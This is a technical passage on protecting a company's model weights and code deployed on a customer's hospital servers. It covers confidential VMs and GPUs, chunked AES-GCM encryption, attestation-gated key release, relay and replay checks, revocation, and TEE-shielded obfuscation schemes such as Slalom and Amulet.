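As ANSSI noted, protected hardware does not hide the program that starts first. Puddu, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out in *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments* that this applies to both SGX enclaves and SEV machines.

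The company therefore starts with a public loader, checks its measurement and opens an encrypted connection to it. It then sends either the secret code or a key that decrypts code already on the server. Sending only the key saves time when the program is large. Sending the code itself leaves nothing, not even ciphertext, for the hospital to copy while the program is not running.

Intel's Protected Code Loader works on a single SGX enclave. The enclave's program file is normally readable on disk, so a tool from Intel encrypts it when the company builds the program. A small library in the enclave stays readable and decrypts the rest as the enclave loads. A helper enclave can store the key on the server in a form that only the company's enclaves on that processor can open, so the program can restart without contacting the company each time. Developers have to build all of this into their own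 software.

SecureTF, built by Le Quoc and colleagues, protects Python programs that use the machine-learning library TensorFlow. A layer in the enclave decrypts files when Python opens them. This resembles ENC's decrypting folder, except that the decrypted code stays in memory that the operating system cannot read. Python loads many of its libraries after SGX has taken its measurement, so the measurement does not cover them and secureTF has to authenticate each one separately. One company used secureTF on a public cloud to turn handwritten documents into text, encrypting both its Python code and its models. SecureTF supported only ordinary processors, since no confidential GPUs were on sale at the time. Le Quoc and colleagues considered adding GPU support, but the owner would have had to trust the GPU and its connection to the processor.

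WebAssembly is a compact instruction format designed for web browsers, and programmers can compile code from more than 40 languages into it. The enclave starts a public runtime, which executes WebAssembly instructions, and receives the secret program after attestation. The runtime is small, which keeps the trusted computing base small, and it can restrict what the secret program does. For example, TWINE, a runtime that Ménétrey and colleagues developed for SGX, gives a program only the file and network access that its settings allow. This should appeal to a hospital that is asked to run code it cannot read. However, Puddu and colleagues found that WebAssembly instructions leak through side channels far more readily than native code, which a processor executes directly.

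NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a larger package, in which the model provider ships an encrypted VM image and encrypted model files. The VM can run a standard serving program such as vLLM. The launch files for NVIDIA's reference implementation include firmware and an operating-system kernel, which presumably stay readable and act as the public loader. NVIDIA's confidential containers apply the same idea to a smaller package. The confidential VM downloads an encrypted container and unpacks it in protected memory, so the host never handles the readable version.

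For a large language model on GPUs, the encrypted VM image and the encrypted container are the practical choices. SGX does not extend to GPUs, and most serving software mixes Python, native libraries and GPU programs that would be hard to fit into an enclave or translate into WebAssembly. The drawback is that the company must secure a whole operating system.

### Packaging 140 gigabytes of weights

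Suppose the company encrypts the 140-gigabyte example model with AES-GCM. One AES-GCM call can encrypt at most 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, about 68.7 gigabytes, because the cipher numbers its 16-byte blocks with a 32-bit counter. The company must therefore split the file into at least three pieces.

A chunk size of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes) is more manageable than one of several tens of gigabytes. AES-GCM attaches a short value called a tag to each chunk to detect alterations. The loader has to process the entire chunk before it can check the tag, and it should not use any of the decrypted data until then, so very large chunks would need a great deal of memory for unchecked data. The loader can also decrypt several 64 MiB chunks at once on different processor cores.

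140,000,000,000 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 2,086.2

The file therefore needs 2,087 chunks, and the last is only about 11 megabytes. Each chunk carries a 16-byte tag and a 12-byte nonce, which is a number that must never repeat under the same key.

2,087 × 28 = 58,436 bytes

The overhead is about 58 kilobytes for the whole model. If two chunks share a nonce, an attacker could compare them and learn about their contents. The company can avoid this by choosing a new key for every release and using each chunk's number as its nonce.

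Encrypting each chunk separately creates a new problem. Every chunk has a valid tag of its own, so the hospital could rearrange the chunks or leave some out without invalidating any tag. AES-GCM has a feature for this called associated data, which the cipher does not encrypt but does include when it computes the tag. For chunk number i, the company computes

(Cᵢ, Tᵢ) = AES-GCM(K, Nᵢ, Pᵢ, Aᵢ), where Aᵢ = (model name, version, i, 2,087)

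Here K is the key, Nᵢ the nonce, Pᵢ the readable chunk, Cᵢ its ciphertext and Tᵢ the tag. The loader computes the expected Aᵢ for each position instead of reading it from the file. If someone swaps chunks 17 and 18, the loader checks chunk 18 as though it were chunk 17, and the tag does not match. If someone removes the last chunk, the loader detects that only 2,086 remain.

The hospital could still replace the entire file with an older release, perhaps because the newer one has tighter restrictions. The old release's chunks are all genuine and in the right order, so a loader that took the version number from the file would accept them. The loader has to get the right version number from a source the hospital does not control. For example, the key broker can send the version number with the key, or the company can stop releasing the old key. SecureTF has a harder version of this problem because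 its files can change while the program runs. It keeps the information about each chunk inside the enclave and uses a separate service to track changes, so it can detect an outdated file.

Chunks of equal size also conceal the model's structure, which CryptoTensors leaves readable. Here the hospital can see only the total size.

After the loader checks a chunk, the plaintext is in the confidential VM's memory. The GPU driver re-encrypts it with the key it shares with the GPU, and the GPU decrypts it. The loader should then erase its copy, because a flaw in the VM's software could expose that copy as well as the one on the GPU.

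### Accidental copies of the plaintext

The hardware hides the VM's memory, but it does not stop the VM's software from writing secrets elsewhere. The VM's disk is usually a file on the hospital's server, so the hospital's administrator can read anything the VM writes there unencrypted.

| Source of the copy | What it may contain | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, memory that the VM moves to disk when it runs short | Weights, code and keys | Switch it off, or encrypt it with a key that exists only inside the VM |
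| Crash dumps | All the memory of the failed program | Switch them off, or encrypt them so that only the company can read them |
| Compiled-kernel caches | GPU programs compiled for this model, sometimes with the weights built in | Keep the cache in protected memory |
| Logs and console messages | Prompts, answers and fragments of code | Filter them before they leave the VM |
| Debugging tools | Anything the running program can access | Leave them out, and refuse the key to machines in debugging mode |

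Serving software often compiles kernels, small programs that run on the GPU, for a particular model and saves them so that the next start is faster. Python similarly saves a translated copy of the programs it loads. These cached files are easy to overlook, but if they go to an unencrypted disk, the hospital can study the company's optimisations even though the original code arrived encrypted.

Under the general rule in NVIDIA's architecture summary, any component that can access readable weights, prompts, answers or intermediate results must be inside the protected area. The rule covers the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model need not reprocess the conversation for each new word. Some serving programs move this cache to main memory or disk when the GPU is full. A monitoring tool on the host that collects detailed traces would also break the rule.

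Console messages can leave the VM without passing through a disk. NVIDIA's published launch commands for its reference implementation send the VM's text console to the host, so an error message that prints a few lines of the secret program would appear on the host administrator's screen.

Other leaks come from tools that engineers normally rely on. NVIDIA's reference VM therefore has remote login switched off. In its container design, a fixed policy inside the VM blocks the host from running commands there, including through "kubectl exec", which administrators use to open a command line in a running container. In confidential mode, the GPU disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, because an observer could infer from the counters what the program is doing. A separate developer mode switches the counters back on, but a GPU in this mode fails attestation, according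 to NVIDIA's release notes. AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs also have debugging settings that let the hypervisor read the VM's memory. The signed report includes these settings, but the broker will refuse the key only if it checks them.

NVIDIA makes the model provider responsible for securing the VM image. A mistake in the image could expose the weights to the hospital even if the hardware works as designed.

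### Who ships models this way

Much of the commercial activity in 2026 consists of previews and announcements. In April, IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reported that Gemini models running on Blackwell GPUs were in preview on Google Distributed Cloud, Google's system for running its services on customers' premises. The promise was that even the infrastructure's operators would be unable to see prompts and fine-tuning data, but the article did not mention the weights. The announcement at Dell's trade show a month later did promise to protect the model, but it too offered only a preview and plans.

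Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave. A model owner could presumably rent protected machines from these providers, but the list does not show that anyone runs secret weights on such machines. Corvex (2026), a smaller cloud company, announced in March that it had completed and verified a production deployment on B200 systems, with encrypted NVLink and attestation of both processors and GPUs. The evidence is its own press release, which names no customer or model.

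Other projects are at the testing stage. NVIDIA validated its encrypted VM design on Dell servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs each, using key-management software from the security company Fortanix. The standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux, lacked full support for hosting either AMD's or Intel's confidential VMs, so operators had to install special builds or a newer version. In October 2025, Red Hat was exploring a similar design with the open-source project Tinfoil, which would deliver the weights in encrypted containers. Red Hat said the work was not part of a supported product.

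NVIDIA has also begun to offer Confidential Bare Metal, which provides protection without a confidential VM. Super Protocol (2026), a company that works with confidential GPUs, reports that NVIDIA announced it for existing Grace Blackwell systems in October 2026. The tenant has to build and secure all the software on the machine, including the host operating system. In the hospital example, the company would therefore have to supply the server's operating system and keep the hospital's administrators out of it, which many hospitals would probably refuse.

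The better-documented production cases are older and involve much smaller programs. Le Quoc and colleagues reported in 2021 that four unnamed customers were using secureTF in production. Ménétrey and colleagues described a production deployment of TWINE at Credora, a fintech company that calculates credit scores. Two of the paper's authors worked at Credora, so the account is first-hand but not independent. Both systems ran in SGX on ordinary processors. The 2026 announcements involve far more valuable models, but none names a customer that runs a leading developer's secret weights on its own servers in regular production.

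## Releasing the key after checking the machine

The hospital cannot use an encrypted model until it receives the key from the key broker. The broker sends the key only after remote attestation, in which a verifier checks a signed statement of the TEE's measurements against reference values approved in advance.

The hospital can copy the encrypted file as often as it likes, but it can run the model only on machines and software that meet the company's conditions.

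### NVIDIA's release procedure

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure for the encrypted VM design in its 2026 reference architecture. In the hospital example it would work as follows:

1. The company builds and signs a VM image that contains the model server.
2. It encrypts the model files and writes a release policy, which states the conditions for handing over the key. It loads the key and the policy into a key-management system at the hospital.
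3. The hospital sets up the server's firmware and operating system and switches the GPU to confidential mode.
4. The hospital launches the company's VM with the approved devices attached.
5. The verifier issues a nonce, in this case a random number that it uses only once.
6. A program in the VM collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, together with the VM's measurements, all bound to the nonce.
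7. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and the policy.
8. The key broker, which is part of the key-management system, confirms who is requesting the key and what the verifier decided. It then sends the key into the VM over a secure channel.
9. The VM decrypts the model in protected memory and starts accepting questions.

The hospital performs steps 3 and 4 without supervision. If it uses different firmware or disables a security feature, the evidence should differ from the reference values and the verifier should reject it.

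NVIDIA has a similar procedure for containers, in which a program called Kata starts each group of containers inside its own measured VM. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for that design, the operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the reference values. A hospital that could register any value could approve a VM with a copying tool in it, so the company should check every value before its broker uses it.

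The company can calculate the reference measurement of a VM image it built itself. For the GPU, it relies on signed reference measurements that NVIDIA publishes for its own components through a service described in its *Architecture Overview*. The processor maker's software can be harder to check. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS reports testing attestation on Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. Using public source code, it rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX evidence and obtained the expected hash. It found no way to do the same for the TDX module, the program that manages the VM's private memory, so it had to accept that measurement on trust.

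### The exchange in symbols

The model's key, K, has to reach the VM through a network and a host system that the hospital controls. The software inside the VM, called the guest, therefore creates a new key pair when it starts, with public key pk and private key sk. The private key never leaves protected memory.

1. The verifier chooses a random nonce n and sends it to the guest.
2. The guest computes r = H(pk ‖ n), where H is a hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other.
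3. The processor produces evidence E = (m, s, r) and a signature σ over all of E. Here m stands for the measurements and s for the security settings.
4. The guest sends E, σ, pk and the GPU's evidence G to the verifier.
5. The verifier makes the following checks:
   - The signature σ is valid, and its certificates lead back to the chip maker without any that the chip maker has revoked.
   - r equals H(pk ‖ n), and n is recent and unused.
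   - m is among the approved measurements.
   - s shows that debugging is off and the other required protections are on.
   - G is valid and shows an approved GPU state.
6. If every check succeeds, the broker computes c = Enc(pk, K) and sends c to the guest.
7. The guest recovers K = Dec(sk, c) and uses it to decrypt the model.

The hospital can record n, E, σ, pk and c, but it can't recover K from them without sk. It also can't edit the evidence, because any change to m, s or r invalidates the signature.

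On Intel's TDX, m is a set of values. One covers the TDX module and another the VM's initial firmware. Four further registers record what the VM loads as it starts. Software can add an entry to such a register but cannot overwrite it. Each addition works like this:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

Each program measures the next one before starting it. For example, if the hospital replaces the operating system's kernel, the register takes a different value, and nobody knows how to find later entries that would bring it back to the approved value.

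TDX evidence has a 64-byte field for r, which fits a hash but is far too short for some public keys. The VM cannot sign the evidence, so it passes a local report to a quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs elsewhere on the server and signs reports for remote parties. The hospital runs this program too, but SGX is supposed to keep the hospital from getting the signing key. An attacker who extracted such a key could sign false evidence that passed every check.

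### Four requests that should fail

Suppose the hospital tries to get the key for a machine that does not meet the policy. The processor's signature is genuine in each case below.

| What the hospital does | What the evidence contains | Which check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a report recorded last week | An r computed from last week's nonce | r does not equal H(pk ‖ n) |
| Adds a boot option that opens a command line | A different value in a startup register | m is not among the approved measurements |
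| Starts the approved VM in debug mode | The approved m, but a setting that permits debugging | s does not match the policy |
| Leaves the GPU outside confidential mode | No valid evidence of an approved GPU state | The check of G |

The replayed report would be of limited use even without the nonce, because the broker would encrypt K to last week's public key, and the private key should have disappeared when that VM shut down. But an older version of the software might have had a bug that exposed its private key. With the nonce, the hospital has to prove that an approved machine is running now.

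A boot option is a short instruction to the operating system, and adding one word can open a command line inside the VM, so the measurement has to cover the options as well as the programs. To do this, CENSUS bundled the kernel, its startup files and its options into one file. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* also lists the security settings and the attached disks and network devices as part of the approved launch.

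Debug mode is easier to overlook because a VM in debug mode can contain exactly the approved software while the hypervisor reads its memory. A verifier that compared only measurements would accept it. CENSUS used a program inside the measured VM to check that the GPU was in confidential mode, not in developer mode, and ready for work. The attestation report does not show whether the GPU is ready, so the company has to rely on the program to check this.

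A measurement can be correct but too broad to distinguish one workload from another. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system that protects a whole server node and starts containers on it later. The launch measurement covers the node, so containers running different programs have the same measurement. If the broker checked only that measurement, any container on an approved node could get the model's key. Confidential AI therefore gives each workload its own identity. A container that runs a different program, or the same program with different arguments, gets no key. NVIDIA's container design largely avoids the problem by giving each group of containers a separate VM.

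### Relaying evidence from another machine

The nonce shows that evidence is new, but not which machine it came from. If the guest put only n in the signed evidence and sent its public key separately, the hospital could get the model's key with two machines. One would run the approved VM, and the other would be an ordinary server that the hospital controls completely.

The ordinary server requests the key and receives the nonce n. It forwards n to the approved VM, which returns genuine evidence containing the approved measurements and the correct nonce. The ordinary server adds its own public key, pk′, and sends both to the verifier. Every check succeeds, so the broker sends Enc(pk′, K) and the hospital decrypts it.

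With r = H(pk ‖ n), the ordinary server cannot substitute its own key pk′. The verifier would compute H(pk′ ‖ n), which does not match the r that the processor signed, and the hospital cannot change r without invalidating the signature. If the hospital forwards the approved VM's real public key instead, only that VM can decrypt the broker's reply.

This works only if the approved software creates its own key pair and never accepts a public key from outside. If the guest copied any value it received into r, the hospital could supply H(pk′ ‖ n) and the relay would succeed again. Checking the signature and measurements would not reveal the flaw, because the flawed program would be the one that was approved.

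CENSUS used the same idea with a TLS certificate. Its server generated a key pair and a certificate, then put the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the TDX evidence. The client sent its workload through the same server and accepted later connections only if the server presented that certificate. A proxy between them could forward the encrypted traffic but not read it.

### Connecting the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

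The GPU produces its own signed evidence. Intel (2026) warns in its GPU attestation documentation that a confidential GPU is not a complete TEE because it relies on a confidential VM to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data sent to it. A broker that checked only the GPU might release the key to a VM whose memory the hospital could read.

Checking both the VM and the GPU is still not enough if they could belong to different machines. The hospital might own two GPUs, one in confidential mode and one in ordinary mode, and attach the ordinary one to the approved VM. It could then send the VM's evidence together with evidence from the confidential GPU. Using the same nonce for both would not reveal the mismatch, because the hospital can forward a nonce to any machine it owns.

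The software in the VM has to make the connection. It obtains the GPU's report itself and checks that the GPU that signed the report is also the one at the other end of its encrypted session. The guest can then include the GPU's evidence in the value that the processor signs:

r = H(pk ‖ n ‖ G)

The verifier already knows from m that approved software computed r. It can therefore conclude that this software examined the GPU described in G, and that pk belongs to the same guest.

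CENSUS linked the processor and GPU checks differently. Intel's combined attestation service did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so the team checked the processor first. They then requested the GPU's result over a connection secured with the certificate from the processor's evidence. This ensured that the result came from the VM they had just approved, and they relied on that VM's software to attest to its own GPU.

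Both methods depend on the GPU's driver inside the VM. The GPU's report covers its firmware, including firmware that the driver loads, but CENSUS points out that it doesn't show whether the driver is trustworthy. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session and expose the weights. The company must make sure the processor's evidence covers the driver, for example by storing the driver on a read-only disk whose hashes the VM checks against a measured value.

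Intel's Trust Authority service now combines the two results in one signed token. It checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verifier. A single request can cover up to eight GPUs, and the token contains an overall result and details for each GPU. The company's 140-gigabyte example model needs at least two H100s, so the broker should require a successful result for each one.

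### Replacing the weights with zeros

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) proved that, under certain assumptions, the hospital can learn no more about a model from an encrypted copy on its disk than it could through an API. The paper's design runs a company's neural network inside an enclave on a customer's computer. The enclave generates a key pair and attests its public key. The company checks the evidence and sends the encrypted weights, Enc(pk, w). The enclave decrypts them, runs the model on the customer's queries and returns the results.

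The proof compares this system with an imitation built using only API access. It changes the real system into the imitation step by step and shows that the customer is very unlikely to notice any of the changes.

1. The customer might obtain the weights by forging evidence for an enclave that does not exist. Hanzlik and colleagues assume that nobody can forge attestation except with negligible probability, so stopping the experiment whenever this happens makes almost no difference. From here on, the private key that matches pk must be inside a genuine enclave.
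2. Instead of running the enclave, the experiment sends each question straight to the original model. The answers are the same because the enclave runs the same model.
3. The experiment replaces Enc(pk, w) with Enc(pk, 0), an encryption of zeros. Secure encryption prevents the customer from telling the two apart. The answers do not change either, because since the previous step they no longer come from the encrypted weights.

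The customer now has a ciphertext that contains nothing about the weights and a set of answers that an API could have supplied. If ε₁ is the chance of forging attestation and ε₂ is the customer's advantage in telling the two ciphertexts apart, then

| Pr[customer answers "real" in the real system] − Pr[customer answers "real" in the imitation] | ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

This is an instance of the earlier ideal guarantee, where Enc(pk, 0) is the part the simulator must generate. The zeros must be as long as the weights, because encryption does not hide length. The hospital's deployment adds a layer because the broker encrypts K, and K encrypts the model. The same argument works if the experiment first replaces the K inside c with zeros. Once c no longer depends on K, the experiment can replace the contents of the model file too.

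The proof assumes a perfect enclave with no side channels, so it does not establish how secure real hardware is. Hanzlik and colleagues advised against using the SGX processors of the time after a severe attack on them. They also assumed that the model's architecture was public. In their formal game, the customer chooses the queries but cannot feed the enclave an altered ciphertext, which a real operator could easily do. A deployment therefore needs encryption that also detects alterations, such as AES-GCM for the model file.

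A company using MLCapsule can sell a fixed number of queries by keeping a counter in the enclave's encrypted state, which the customer's computer stores. SGX alone does not guarantee that this state is current, so the customer could restore an old copy and get the used queries back. Hanzlik and colleagues point to hardware counters and distributed checks as ways to prevent this. Restoring an old copy would not reveal the weights, but the company would lose control over how much the customer uses them.

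### Who runs the verifier and the key broker

The verifier never needs to hold the model's key, but if it wrongly approves an unprotected machine, the broker will release the key to that machine. A dishonest broker can also copy the key without any false evidence. The company therefore has to trust both the verifier and the broker, or find a way to check them.

The company could use Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services. CENSUS notes that such a service becomes another party to trust, and that the client still has to check the nonce, the signature on the service's result and any conditions the client has set. The company could instead check TDX evidence directly with its own verifier, using certificates and revocation lists that Intel publishes. This takes more work but removes one service from the trusted computing base. The company would still have to trust Intel, which makes the processor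 and supplies the certificates.

Outside services can also delay a restart. If NVIDIA's verifier is slow or unavailable, Intel's combined service returns no token, and the nonce may expire while the guest waits. Intel offers a local GPU verifier that doesn't call NVIDIA's attestation service, but it still fetches reference measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA. A hospital with no internet connection would need another way to get this information.

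The company's safest option is to run the broker on its own premises. Corvex, the cloud company that announced a deployment on B200 systems, also offers Secure Model Weights, a product in which the model builder verifies the host before releasing a key. According to Corvex's press release, the exchange uses ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. Without that resistance, the hospital could record c today and recover K from it if someone later broke the public-key encryption.

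Running the broker at the company also has drawbacks for the hospital. The VM cannot start without a connection to the broker, and the company can stop the service by refusing a key request. Presumably for such reasons, NVIDIA's procedure puts the key-management system on the customer's premises. But the hospital's administrators may then control the server that holds the key. They could add their own measurement to the release policy, or replace the broker with a version that ignores the policy. Signing the policy would prevent the unauthorised edit but not the replacement of the broker.

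The company could keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. That helps only if the hospital's administrators cannot change the rules under which the module releases the key. Confidential AI runs the broker itself in a confidential VM. The company could then attest the broker before giving it the key, and withhold the key if the broker had been modified. The hospital would still own the broker's hardware, so a physical attack that worked on the model's VM might also work on the broker.

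The guest may also need to check the broker. An impostor would not know K, but it could supply a different key and a different model encrypted with it. The hospital's staff would then get answers from a model that nobody had approved. Calimero Network's *Verification & Measurement* describes a design in which each node, every time it starts, verifies the key service's attestation with a fresh nonce before requesting a key. The key service then verifies the node's attestation. Alternatively, the company could put its public signature key in the measured VM image, and the guest could reject any model without a valid signature from the company.

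### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Every company that ships models this way has to specify the conditions for releasing the key, and so far each vendor's system does this differently. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, proposed a common format called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It is an open specification in developer preview, with a Python software kit and a set of tests.

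A manifest identifies one set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking it. According to *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's chief platform officer Imran Siddique, these conditions include the approved measurements of the serving software and the evidence that the hardware must provide. The model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key broker, both sign the manifest. The custodian could be the hospital or an outside firm, though the hospital would be a poor choice for a company that distrusts it.

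The exchange is close to the one in symbols above. The broker issues a single-use challenge, and the guest returns evidence bound to the challenge and to a temporary public key. The broker encrypts the model's key to that public key, so relaying another machine's evidence should not help an attacker. The broker also stores the identity of the manifest it has approved. Without this, an attacker could write a more lenient manifest, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request, and the signatures would be valid.

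OPAQUE reports that it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers on Azure and Google Cloud, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The company also reports that two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Nobody outside OPAQUE appears to have repeated the hardware runs.

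The public demonstration is much more limited. The broker and the protected program run in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder for the key. In Siddique's two runs, the broker released the placeholder for an approved measurement and refused to release it for a changed one because that measurement was not on the list. This shows that the code applies the rule correctly, but it does not test the hardware's secrecy or the encrypted delivery of the key.

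The test suite has 91 cases at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10), which cover the signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, the handling of the key afterwards and how a model relates to versions derived from it. The reference software passes all of them, but the tests use made-up certificate authorities and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence, which the hospital's deployment would need most. The company would have to test the whole exchange on the server model it plans to use.

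Even a complete implementation would have the same limits as any attestation. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature does not show whether the signing key was authorised or extracted by an attacker. Siddique warns that approving a program does not remove any function it has for exporting the weights. WCM gives the parties a precise record of what they approved, but someone still has to inspect the software before signing.

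### What revocation can do

The company can later withdraw its permission by removing the VM's measurement from the release policy. It might do this because researchers have found a flaw in the approved VM or because the hospital has stopped paying. Chip makers can revoke the certificates of compromised hardware, and NVIDIA can revoke the certificates behind its signed reference measurements. Each of these steps makes the next request for a key fail.

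A verifier at the hospital may accept a certificate after it has been revoked. If the verifier works offline, it uses a stored list of revoked certificates, and the hospital could block updates to that list. The policy can set a maximum age for the list, but then someone has to deliver updates regularly.

The broker cannot take back the key after releasing it. The key and the weights are in the VM's protected memory, and the VM can continue to serve the model until it shuts down. A restart erases that memory, so the guest has to attest again and the broker can refuse to release the key. Refusing does not stop a guest that has saved the key or the weights for later use. MLCapsule's enclave deliberately stores the weights on the customer's computer, encrypted with a key that the same enclave can recover. The customer can then use the model offline without further contact with the company, but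 the company cannot withdraw its permission.

WCM addresses this by making permission expire. The guest must renew it at set intervals or stop serving and erase the key. With a 24-hour interval, a machine could continue for up to a day after the company revoked its permission, but no longer, even if the hospital disconnected the server from the network. But a broker or connection failure lasting more than a day would also stop a legitimate deployment, and doctors would lose their summaries.

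The guest must enforce the expiry itself, so it needs a clock that the hospital cannot slow down or set back. When the permission expires, the serving program must stop, and it should erase both the weights and the key. Siddique cautions that a status change in the Python software does not prove that the key has gone from memory. Programs often make several copies of their data, and the company must make sure that every copy is erased.

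None of this helps once the key has left protected memory, because anyone who has the key can decrypt the file without the broker. The company can use a new key for the next version of the model, but the old version stays exposed. NVIDIA's component list requires the broker to record the key, the request and the policy version for each decision. These records would help the company identify which machines had received the stolen key, as long as the hospital could not edit them.

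## Running disguised weights on an unprotected accelerator

Releasing the key only to an approved machine requires a GPU that can keep the weights from its host, and most GPUs cannot. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) write in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that mature support for this barely extends beyond recent NVIDIA server GPUs. Suppose the hospital wants to run the company's model on doctors' laptops. A laptop's processor may have a small TEE, but the TEE has too little memory and is too slow for a large model. The laptop's GPU is fast enough, but an administrator can read its memory.

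TEE-shielded partitioning splits the work between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and a GPU. The TEE disguises the weights and keeps the secret needed to undo the disguise, and the GPU does the heavy arithmetic on the disguised weights. The main attraction is speed on devices people already own.

### Slalom hides the inputs but not the weights

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), an influential early system, was designed to protect a user's input from a server that already had the model, so it did not hide the weights from the GPU. Nearly all of a neural network's computation is multiplication by weights. In VGG16, an image-recognition model, the other steps took about 1.5% of the computation. Slalom keeps those steps in an SGX enclave and sends the multiplications to the GPU.

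For a layer with input x and weights W, the exchange works like this:

1. Before the request arrives, the enclave picks a random mask r and computes u = rW.
2. The enclave sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (x + r)W, which equals xW + u.
4. The enclave subtracts u to obtain y = xW.

The enclave uses each mask only once, so the GPU's owner learns nothing about x from x + r.

The GPU could return a wrong answer, so Slalom also checks the result with Freivalds' algorithm. The enclave chooses a secret random vector s and computes t = Ws in advance. If y is correct, then y·s = x·t, and a wrong y is very unlikely to pass. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this check takes 8,192 multiplications, while computing the layer takes nearly 17 million.

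With both masking and checking, Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many inputs per second as an enclave working alone. But the GPU needs W in readable form. This is acceptable if the server's operator owns the model, but in the hospital example it would expose the weights.

### A cheap disguise for the weights

The TEE could try to mask the weights in the same way, by giving the GPU W + R, where R is a random matrix. The TEE would then have to subtract xR from each result. It can't compute xR in advance because x changes with every request, and computing xR for each request takes as much work as computing xW. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out that this would leave no reason to use the GPU. Designers have therefore looked for disguises that the TEE can undo with little computation, such as reordering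 the columns or multiplying them by secret numbers.

The following example is only an illustration and is not Amulet's scheme, which comes next. Let

W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and x = (1, 2)

where each inner bracket is a row of W. The correct result is Wx = (1×1 + 2×2, 3×1 + 4×2) = (5, 11).

The TEE swaps the two columns of W, then multiplies the first row by 2 and the second by 5. The GPU receives

W′ = [[4, 2], [20, 15]]

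The TEE also swaps the two numbers in x and sends (2, 1). The GPU computes (4×2 + 2×1, 20×2 + 15×1) = (10, 55). The TEE divides the first number by 2 and the second by 5, which gives (5, 11).

The GPU never received W, and the TEE did very little computation. For an n × n matrix, the TEE does n divisions and the GPU does n² multiplications, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix.

### How Amulet works

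Many schemes of this kind are slow because they send data back to the TEE after every multiplication. Zhou and colleagues timed one block of BERT, a small language model, under a scheme called ArrowCloak. The block took 923 milliseconds, but the GPU was computing for only about 6. Disguising the data, moving it and undoing the disguise took up the rest. They tested a simple prototype, so a polished product would probably be faster.

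Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, reduce the traffic to two exchanges per request, one before the computation and one after it. On the hospital's laptop, Amulet would work as follows:

1. The laptop downloads the encrypted model, and its TEE obtains the key from the company's server after remote attestation.
2. The TEE decrypts the model and disguises the weights.
3. The TEE puts the disguised weights in ordinary memory, where the GPU can use them.
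4. A doctor submits a request, which goes to the TEE.
5. The TEE masks the request, and the GPU runs it through the whole disguised model.
6. The masked result goes back to the TEE.
7. The TEE removes the mask and shows the doctor the final answer, without the model's confidence scores.

Steps 1 to 3 happen once, and the rest happen for every request.

The TEE disguises the weights Wᵢ of layer i as Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ, where the Qs are secret matrices filled with random numbers. Each disguised weight is therefore a mixture of many original ones. The layer's input X arrives as PXQᵢ₋₁, where P is another secret random matrix, and the GPU computes

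(PXQᵢ₋₁)(Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ) = PXWᵢQᵢ

The product has the mask that the next layer is built to cancel, so the TEE doesn't have to intervene between layers. This lets Amulet use a much denser disguise than reordering and scaling. The TEE keeps the same Qs for every request, but it makes a new P each time and subtracts a fresh random matrix from the input, so that the hospital can't learn about the disguise by choosing its questions.

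The steps between multiplications are harder to disguise. One common step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which would give the wrong result on a mixture. In Amulet, the GPU first converts the mixture into a larger, shuffled table of the original values, each multiplied by positive random numbers. These factors do not change any signs, so ReLU still works, and the GPU then restores the mixture. The extra matrices increased the size of the files for ResNet-152, an image-recognition model, from 223 to 677 megabytes.

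Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on twelve models, using a laptop with an Intel Core i7-10870H processor, which supports SGX, and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super GPU with 8 GB of memory. Amulet did not change the models' classifications. It took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the models unprotected on the same GPU, but was eight to nine times as fast as running them entirely in the TEE.

The largest model in Amulet's tests was GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights. The language models classified sentences, which takes one pass through the model, whereas writing a summary takes a pass for every token. Preparing fresh masks for one pass of the smallest GPT-2 took 0.72 seconds. At that rate, preparing masks for a 300-token summary would take about three and a half minutes. The laptop could do this while idle, but the tests do not show that it would be practical for a busy ward.

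### How strong is Amulet's disguise?

Mao and colleagues present proofs that someone who sees the disguised weights and the masked data gains no information about the original weights. They also plot the weights before and after disguising and find very different distributions. Their evaluation covers speed, accuracy, preparation time and storage, but no attempt to extract a model.

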